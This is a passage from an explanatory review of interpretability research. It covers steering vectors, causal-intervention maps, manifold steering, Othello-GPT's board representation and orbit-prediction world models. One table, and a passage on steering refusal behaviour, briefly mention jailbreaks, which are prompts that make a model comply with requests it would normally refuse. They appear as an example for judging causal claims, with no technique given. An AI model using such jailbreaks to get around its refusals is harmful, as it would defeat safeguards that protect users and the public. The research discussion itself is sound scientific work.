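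The theorem guarantees only that such maps exist, but Sutter and colleagues found that training can often produce them. In one task, a network was given two pairs of items and had to decide whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. On small networks with random parameters, which can't do the task, a non-linear map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%. On the name task, non-linear maps were nearly perfect for Pythia models with random parameters at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These networks don't meet the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

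The choice of map also affected conclusions about where a network stores a variable. In trained networks, linear maps were much less successful at identifying the results of the equality comparisons in the third layer than in earlier ones. The difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

If researchers allow only linear maps, a high score can be informative, but they have assumed that the network encodes its variables linearly, which is part of what they set out to learn. They will also miss any variables encoded non-linearly. If they allow any map, they avoid this assumption, but even a perfect score is no longer evidence for one algorithm over another. Researchers faced the same trade-off when they debated how powerful a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues note that they never resolved that debate.

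One response is to restrict the map for reasons that don't depend on its score. For example, the output weights of GPT-2's MLP take weighted sums of its activations, which is a reason to look for linear encodings there. There is less reason to do so in the middle of the residual stream, because later layers can compute non-linear functions of it. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect that the variable is encoded linearly. Even then, the restriction is not enough, because dormant pathways and inflated effects both arise with a single linear direction.

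Another response is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly, which suggests that it had memorised how to handle particular names. Testing on new examples of a familiar kind is a much weaker check, since the maps for random networks did well on those.

Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every problem either. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on names, objects and sentence templates absent from its training data, and it still had its misleading effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that inflated effects persisted on new templates for the name task, although on some other tasks the effects often disappeared when the test sentences were constructed differently. New inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its training examples, but a dormant pathway may work equally well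 on any input.

Researchers can also apply the same kind of map to a random network and compare its accuracy with the trained network's. This works only if the map is weak enough to leave room for improvement, and the most flexible maps were not. It may be more informative to ask how complex a map has to be to succeed. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, while one- and two-layer maps became perfect only later. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the encoding is linear, but that they can't justify the inference formally. The linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model, so even they may have learned part of the task themselves.

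## Steering: control of behaviour and what it shows

Unlike an interchange intervention, which tests a proposed algorithm, steering can be done without one. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as politeness, finds a direction in the activations associated with it, and adds that direction while the network runs. If the model then writes more politely, that does not by itself show that it represents politeness.

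### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, wrote 50 pairs for each of five traits, including formality and politeness. If x⁺ has more of the trait and x⁻ less, the steering vector at a given layer is the average difference in activation over the n pairs:

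v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].

To steer the model on a new prompt x, the researcher replaces h(x) with

h(x) + αv,

where α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way.

Steering adds the same amount to a value whatever that value already is, whereas an interchange intervention replaces it with the value from another run. Suppose one number in the two-machine network equals d, and we make a steering vector by subtracting the activations on "bb" (d = −2) from those on "aa" (d = 2). The vector adds 4 to that number. This gives 2 on "bb", the same result as swapping in the value from "aa". But it gives 6 on "aa", which no two-letter string produces. Swapping in the value from another run on "aa" would leave the number at 2.

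Large pushes also cause a problem because transformers rescale activations to a standard size before most operations. As α grows, the rescaled activation depends more on v and less on the prompt.

### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks into three levels, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The table applies these levels to their refusal example from the first section and extends that example to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

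| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change the rate of refusal? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
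| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have caused refusal on that run | The same change would work on other inputs |

Evidence from one level does not establish claims at the next. Counterfactual claims, which are at the third level, require more than rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed, because they also have to specify what stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when such reruns give the right answer.

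Steering belongs to the second level. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a successful steering vector is a "control handle". Claiming that the model represents the concept also means claiming that the vector corresponds to an internal variable through which the model normally produces its output. They checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported.

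### Which direction is the right one?

Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an equivalence class if the available evidence can't distinguish between them. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is the same for every hypothesis in the class but differs between classes. If the evidence comes from swaps in the two-machine network, the letter count, the log-odds and the probability of machine A form one class, and a variable with only two values belongs to another.

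The classes depend on what researchers can do. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet.

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering can't identify a unique vector. Let o be the network's logits, the scores that it turns into probabilities for the next token, and let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that gives each logit's sensitivity to each number in the activation. For small pushes,

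o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x) + αJv.

They assume that the network's functions are smooth almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal differences in the trait, and that J is not zero, so steering can have some effect. Now suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so Jv₀ = 0. Then, for any number β,

J(v + βv₀) = Jv.

Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect as v. For instance, if an activation has two numbers and the output depends only on the first, then adding (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, −1) has the same effect, although the last two are perpendicular.

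The algebra is correct, but it requires a v₀ that has no effect on any prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that many such vectors exist because the activations vary along few directions, about 60 out of 4,096 in a Llama model. They measured this on 200 prompts, so if each prompt supplied one activation, the count could not have exceeded 199. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions in which activations hardly vary are the ones that don't affect the output.

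Even if the theorem applies, it leaves open whether there is a single effective direction. In the example, all the equivalent vectors add 1 to the first number and differ only in the part that has no effect.

The experiments used classifiers to score text from Llama and Qwen models for each trait. Adding a random vector perpendicular to v changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below 0.2, the conventional cutoff for a negligible effect. In a later test the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisier classifiers.

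The logits were much less stable than the scores. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moved them more, by 57.8. But replacing a vector with an unrelated one of the same length changes the input about √2 times as much as adding one does. The ratio of the effect of adding to the effect of replacing would therefore be about 0.71 even if the output were equally sensitive to every direction, and for Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68. These results show that a classifier's score is too coarse to determine the vector, but not that the vectors produce the same output.

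They also compared v with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), but the scores they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This is good evidence of equivalence only if both vectors changed the scores substantially compared with no steering.

Other work gives a more direct reason to doubt that each behaviour has only one direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* cites a study that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors, all inducing the same behaviour. Some directions still work better than others. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) started from vectors that improved a model's mathematical reasoning and trained perpendicular replacements at two layers, but neither replacement worked as well as the original.

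### Pushing the output instead of the variable

A steering vector can also change behaviour without changing the variable it is named after. Suppose adding a vector makes the two-machine network more likely to predict "a". If the vector works by raising d, the probability can approach 0.9 but should not exceed it, because even machine A writes "a" only 90% of the time. If the vector instead promotes the letter "a" directly, the probability could reach 0.999. The two mechanisms would be hard to tell apart at moderate steering strengths.

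A vector added to a transformer's residual stream can affect the output directly because, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes, it persists through to the end. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes adding a vector at the last layer as essentially substituting one token for another, for example by making a response begin with "Step".

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies a Gemma model that always put its answers in a code block when asked for JSON. The researchers made a vector by subtracting the output weights for the code-block marker from those for the opening brace of plain JSON. Adding this vector in layers 20 to 25 removed the code block from every answer, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. The same direction also distinguished runs with a code block from runs without one,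 so the researchers describe this as a case where detection and control coincide. But because they built the vector from the weights that score the two competing tokens, it may do little more than raise one score and lower the other. A direction built from the activations themselves was nearly perpendicular to it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoder features. They gave each feature an input score, which measures whether it responds to the tokens it is associated with, and an output score, which measures whether amplifying it makes the model produce those tokens. Few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 didn't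 respond to "hair" at all by this measure, yet amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Amplifying it too much made the model repeat "hair".

Selecting features by output score made steering two to three times as effective. This is useful for control, but it means that researchers who choose features because they steer well will tend to choose ones that promote particular words. Those may not be the features that detect the concept in the input.

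Some steering vectors do more than promote words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* made vectors by taking activations from prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and subtracting activations from prompts without demonstrations. The same vector led the model to give different answers for different words, so it can't have worked by promoting a particular answer. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, whereas the logit lens recovered the answers only around layers 28 to 32. Passing the vectors through the output layer gave incoherent lists of tokens, even for vectors that steered the model to over 90% accuracy.

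*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how several kinds of steering vector affect refusal. The vectors acted mainly through what attention heads copy between tokens, and hardly at all through which tokens the heads attend to. Freezing the attention scores reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%. Vectors made by different methods worked through interchangeable parts of the network when added at the same layer. This supports the view that the vectors use mechanisms the model already has, but it doesn't show that the model activates them in the same way when it refuses without steering.

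Success can also depend on the prompt and the steering strength, α. In the JSON example, every answer had a code block when α was below 2.5, and none did above 3.5. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports each vector's accuracy at the best layer and strength. With new wordings of the prompt, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point for plurals in Gemma, but by 17.6 points for English-to-Spanish translation in one Llama model. These figures are averages, and earlier studies cited in the paper found many individual prompts on which steering pushed behaviour in the wrong direction.

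### Variables that researchers can read but not steer

A direction can carry accurate information about a variable and still be useless for controlling behaviour. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma about real places, people and events and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The difference between their average activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. This direction was nearly orthogonal to one that does promote refusal (cosine −0.06). It could mostly reflect differences between the prompts, such as how unusual the invented names look, rather than whatever leads the model to refuse.

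Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect from behavioural economics, in which people tend to take more risks after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after one they have settled by selling. They made a vector for Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing an open outcome and the other a settled one. The settled prompt scored higher along this direction in 91.1% of another 756 pairs and in 92.9% of 28 pairs written by a different model.

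They then steered Gemma on 648 gambling and investment prompts, which asked it to choose a wager from 1 to 1,000 francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled" and by 12 when they steered towards "open", so reversing the direction did not reverse the effect.

Walsh and Barkett think the most likely explanation for the unchanged wagers is that the direction tracks whether the outcome is settled but isn't connected to the model's choice of a number. Their control experiment suggests that steering may not have changed the variable much in the first place. They steered the model with a similar vector while asking it directly whether each outcome was settled. The share of "settled" answers rose only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and fell to 12.0% when they steered in the opposite direction.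 These figures are only a rough guide, because some of the prompts contained duplicated instructions. But if steering barely changed the variable, the unchanged wagers reveal little about whether the model uses it.

The result also needs a comparison with ordinary prompts. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, judges steering by how closely the steered output matches the output for an input that has actually changed. By this standard, if Gemma bets the same amount after open and settled losses, a perfect steering vector should not change its wagers.

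### When a swap works and a vector does not

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, compared steering with copied activations in a 25.7-million-parameter transformer. The model had to predict the effect of an intervention from observational data. In unfamiliar problems with a confounder (a hidden common cause), it tended to follow the misleading correlation, even though earlier work had found that the causal structure could be decoded from its activations. Xun set the tests and success criteria before collecting the data.

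Xun copied activations from counterpart runs without the error into the middle layers. This restored an average of 89% of the desired change in behaviour on the 48 problems, out of 608 screened, that met the conditions for the test. Xun then added a vector at the same place, calculated separately for each prompt, to reduce the model's constant bias towards the misleading answer, ideally to zero. The bias fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, still above the target of 0.08. The model also became less responsive to the true causal effect.

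Xun concludes that linear steering at this site is not enough. The experiment supports this for the vectors tested, but linear steering could use many others. Each vector was an average over tokens, whereas the copied activations kept the differences between tokens, and those differences may have mattered. The 89% also comes from different problems and a different measure, so the sizes of the two results can't be compared directly. Still, anyone who had tried only the vectors might have wrongly concluded that these layers had little influence on the error.

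The choice of layer can lead to a similar mistake. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in multimodal models, the layer where a probe works best is generally not the best layer for steering. It suggests that steering works best at layers where the model has information about the answer but has not yet committed to a token. A confident probe also doesn't guarantee that steering will have a large effect. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found essentially no correlation (r = −0.002) between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it.

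A failed steering attempt is therefore evidence first against the vector, layer and range of strengths tested. It becomes evidence that the network doesn't use the variable if independent probes confirm that steering changed the variable as intended. If changing the variable in the prompt does alter the behaviour, the information presumably reaches the output by another route.

### Steering along a curve

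The strongest positive results come from concepts whose values have a known order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations over questions with the same correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve formed a loop that followed the order of the week. Such a curve, or a surface with more dimensions, is called a manifold.

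To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with a series of points along a path. With h₀ and h₁ as the activations at the two ends and t running from 0 to 1, the straight path is

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁.

For the curved path, let s be the function that turns a position on the curve into an activation, and let u₀ and u₁ be the positions of the two ends. The path is then

s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

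If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, so it is not especially close to any day. Halfway along the arc between them, the activation is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Steering along the curved path moved the model's answer smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Steering along the straight path made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each path's outputs departed from the model's outputs without intervention. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and compared the resulting path with the curve.

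| Concept | Departure, straight path | Departure, curved path | Reverse path's match to curve (R²) | Straight path's match to curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curve predicts which intermediate answers will appear and in what order, whereas a single steering direction predicts only that a behaviour will become more or less common. Many more results could therefore have contradicted the curve's prediction. For example, a vector that merely promoted the word "Thursday" would not produce Tuesday and Wednesday first.

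However, part of this success follows from how the curve was constructed. The curve passes near the average activation for Tuesday, which comes from runs in which Tuesday was the correct answer, so we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" there. The reverse test is more informative because its search targeted only the outputs. But the search was still confined to 32 dimensions chosen from the same activations, and the match was modest when the variable was age.

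Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a concept with two dimensions. They assigned words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words generated by a random walk between neighbouring squares. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement, and steering along the other moved them sideways. This is evidence of intervention selectivity, which ordinary steering experiments often don't test.

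In a network that predicts video of a car in a valley, the curved path produced images of the car moving smoothly uphill, while the straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars. The paper also reports that distances along the curve matched distances in "behaviour" for this network. But that behaviour was calculated from the same activations, so the images are better evidence.

These experiments rule out many, but not all, of the hypotheses that steering along a single direction leaves open. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so the loop of weekdays might encode the day that answers the question or just the word the model is about to write. Asking the model whether that day falls on a weekend could distinguish the two. If the loop encodes the day, moving along it from Friday to Saturday should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

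## Two test cases: the Othello board and planetary forces

Nobody can write down the process that produced a language model's training text, so researchers have to guess which latent variables to look for. Two experiments, one on the board game Othello and one on planetary motion, avoid this problem because exact rules generated their data. People often cite the Othello experiment as evidence that a network can represent the hidden state behind a sequence, and the planetary experiment as evidence that a network can predict a sequence almost perfectly without representing that state.

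### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then switch to the player's colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square where a player can place a disc. The network never received the board or the rules, and nothing in the tokens indicated that B4 is next to C4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.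 Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

The board is a good variable for testing representational claims because the moves determine it exactly. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's factorisation definition, the map φ from the world to the model is the rules of the game. Finding the board inside the network would also be nontrivial, because discs change colour and so the board is not a linear function of the moves. Different boards can also have the same legal moves, so even a perfect prediction of the legal moves doesn't determine the board.

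Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe (% error) | Non-linear probe (% error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

A linear probe can easily tell whether a square is empty, since that depends only on whether the square's token has occurred. If about half the squares are empty and the probe guesses the colours of the rest, it will be wrong about 25% of the time. Probes on the random network had roughly this error rate, and linear probes on the trained networks did only slightly better. Non-linear probes did much better, but only on the trained networks, which is good evidence that training had made the board more accessible.

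To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the non-linear probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because later layers also take in information that the edit has not changed. They then compared the new board's N legal moves with the network's top N predictions and counted every missing move and every wrong one. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors, whereas its unedited predictions averaged 2.68 against the new board. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without the edit.

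This is stronger evidence than most steering experiments provide. Which moves become legal when a disc changes colour depends on the rest of the board, so the edits can't have worked by promoting particular moves. The low error counts also show that the edits left the other legal moves mostly intact. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce the correct moves for an impossible board. Unlike distributed alignment search, the procedure was designed to change the probe's answer, not the network's output.

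### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board seemed to be essentially non-linear. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or the opponent. Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer with these labels ("mine", "theirs" and "empty"), but never exceeded 75.0% with "black", "white" and "empty".

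The two sets of labels are related by multiplication. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when mt = +1 and white when mt = −1. As in Lee and Kondor's test, a linear probe can't compute this product from m and t, but a non-linear probe can, and probably did. So the apparent non-linearity may have come from the labels rather than the network.

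The new labels also suit the network's task better. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on whether that player is black or white. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network uses this distinction.

A failed probe can therefore mean that the researcher has described the variable in the wrong terms. But someone who keeps redefining a variable will eventually find a definition for which a probe succeeds. In this case the new description was simple, and Nanda and colleagues tested a further prediction that followed from it. When they added the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations at every layer, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as with the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction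 to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

Their comparison with a random network is less useful, because probes on that network were right only 34% to 37% of the time, worse than always answering "empty". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline, the board as it would look if discs were never flipped. Beating it requires information about the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was right 99% of the time and closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

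By Harding's criteria, the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is very good. The network's activations carry information about the board, and editing that information changes the predicted moves accordingly. After an edit, the encoded board is wrong about the actual game, and the predicted moves fit the encoded board. The evidence would be even better if we knew that the network's own rare illegal moves also came from matching errors in the encoded board.

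### Seven models and a measure of similarity

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. With all the synthetic training games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, so the behavioural result does not depend on one design. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

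Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", and say that a model trained on moves can identify positions on a board. The measure behind this claim compares two models. They took both models' final hidden states for the same games and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. In the supervised version, they trained the map on pairs of states from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they used no such pairs. Instead, they trained a second network to tell which model each state came from, and trained the map to make this impossible. After some refinement, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the mapped states and the other model's states. The unsupervised scores in their results table range from 72.6% to 97.2%.

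This procedure never refers to a board, so it can show that two models organise games in similar ways, but not what their states are about. The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis has the same limit. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, so they played much worse than the fully trained ones. High similarity evidently doesn't require an accurate board, since Bart and Mistral had the highest similarity on synthetic games, at 97.2%, but their top predictions were illegal 31.7% and 34.4% of the time. Oddly, the supervised method gave the same two models only 79.1%, although it had the correct pairs to learn from.

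The examples shown from the two best models are more relevant. In these, the square whose vector was closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. This suggests that the models had learned something about the layout, although neighbouring squares may also get similar vectors because players use them at similar points in the game. The edits to Othello-GPT remain better evidence that a network represents the changing board position.

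### Many small rules

If Othello-GPT represents the board, it has to compute it somehow. In a 2024 post, Lin and colleagues argued that the network had learned "a bag of heuristics" rather than the general procedure a programmer would probably write, which would look outwards from the new disc in eight directions and flip whatever it encloses. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the neurons from that work, whose rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should be updated to "theirs". Lin and colleagues also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect particular patterns that make a move legal.

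Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation. The questions could be about the owner of each square, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. Trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance in activation (R² > 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

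They then tested whether these neurons do what the trees describe. For each square, they chose one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal, and set the matching neurons to zero. They compared games where that pattern made the move legal with games where a different pattern did. Excluding squares near the centre, the probability of the move fell by an average of 0.062 in the first group and 0.031 in the second. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases in the first group and 0.76% in the second.

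The tenfold difference shows that the neurons are fairly specific to their patterns. But even in the first group, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases, so the network must have other ways to compute that it is legal. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work on circuits that track changes of ownership across moves and don't fit the rule-based description.

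The network may also not always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where the network's provisional predictions were correct. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, most of them may be legal moves, so simpler clues could be enough. Yet edits to the network's board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors. This fits the view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) that sophisticated mechanisms in language models coexist with simple heuristics.

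A board assembled from such rules still counts as a represented board, because the same direction in Othello-GPT encodes the owner of a given square in every game, and changing the activation along that direction affects whichever moves depend on the square. Later layers can use the result in the same way whether early layers calculate the owner by one general procedure or a thousand special cases. In the tic-tac-toe lookup table, different sequences leading to the same position had no internal state in common, so there it was a good objection that "the board" was just our name for the combined effect of many unrelated detectors.

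The rules in layer 5 even support the claim that the network uses the board. Singh and colleagues gave their decision trees the true state of each square, and the trees worked about as well when given the probes' readings instead. So if a neuron responds when one square is empty, the next is "theirs" and the one after is "mine", its activity depends on the encoded board.

The heuristics do count against the stronger claim, made in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), that Othello-GPT learns an internal model of both the board and the rules of the game. If separate neurons handle flips on separate squares, the network may get the right board without any state that stands for the general rule. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) offers some evidence of greater unity. It notes that separate linear probes ignore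 the distinction between squares and colours, and it reports that the probes' directions share structure. But that structure is in how the network encodes the board, and the network could still compute the board piecemeal.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The second case uses a similar network but a different test. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planet positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what it would be if one assumed each planet stays where it is.

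Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Newton later explained them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned Newtonian mechanics or could only predict orbits. They reasoned that a network that had learned the mechanics should easily learn new quantities that depend on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

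Their method, the inductive bias probe, measures how a network generalises from a few examples. Despite its name, it isn't a probe that reads activations. One of their simpler cases is a walker who starts at the first of five positions on a line. The input is a series of steps, with R for right and L for left. "R" and "RRL" both end at position 2, while "RR" ends at position 3. The method then has five steps:

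1. Choose the state to test, here the walker's position.
2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states. Repeat this to get 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with new random labels every time.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Have every copy predict the labels of the same new inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, count how often the copies give both inputs the same label.

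If the copies generalise by position, "R" and "RRL" should always get the same label, whatever that label is. "R" and "RR" should get the same label only about half the time. With φ(x) for the state of input x and m(x) for a copy's prediction, the two scores are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)),

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Vafa and colleagues rescale R-IB and D-IB so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are necessary because a network that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R-IB but a very poor D-IB.

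Orbits don't have a short list of possible states, so their labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state. For each pair of inputs, the researchers measured how far apart the copies' predictions were. They compared this distance with the one for an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The distances did not match. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

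They also tested force directly. They fine-tuned the network on the force vectors at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, it learned to predict the strength of the force. A program then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't depend on distance. When the same program received the predictions of an oracle with access to the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

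The results show that the predictions didn't follow one simple law, but the strange formulas don't show that the network computes cosines of masses. The program that produced them could combine only a few operations, including sine and cosine, and it would return some formula for any set of bad predictions.

Mass is another problem, because a planet's orbit around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is proportionally harder to accelerate. A network trained on orbits therefore lacks information that the oracle was given. Vafa and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the results were just as poor. The failure on our own solar system is the hardest to explain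 by missing information about mass, because they scaled the forces separately for each planet, so the planet's mass made no difference.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the same orbit network for an explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. Tokens for neighbouring intervals therefore began as unrelated random vectors, and the network had to learn which intervals were close together. A linear probe on the learned vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that without an accurate map of space, the network can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate gravity.

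This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because predictions with an R² above 0.9999 require precise information about position in some form. The network may store that information non-linearly or assemble it in later layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be stored non-linearly, and the Othello case is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on coordinates as continuous numbers, adding a little noise to the inputs so that small errors would not accumulate. These networks predicted orbits better, but what a linear probe could read from them depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, the probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it recovered the force better (about 0.999) than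 the ellipse (about 0.9). They call the networks given 100 positions Keplerian and those given two Newtonian.

The probe's success with force may follow from accurate prediction alone. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration a is related to its successive positions by

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt².

The acceleration is therefore approximately a weighted sum of three positions. In these simulations the force is proportional to the acceleration, so any activation that linearly encodes the two input positions and a good prediction of the next one will also linearly encode the force. Editing the encoded force, as researchers did with the Othello board, would show whether the network uses it.

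The more important result may be that the networks with longer inputs predicted better. Training a network only to predict orbits doesn't favour forces if fitting an ellipse works better. The data don't favour forces either, because Newton's law and Kepler's ellipses describe the same orbits for one planet and one star. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time without calculating a force. So the data-generating process was ambiguous, as it was for Jin and Rinard's one-program corpus. Newton's description is better mainly because it also covers other situations, such as three bodies that attract one another, none of which were in the training data.

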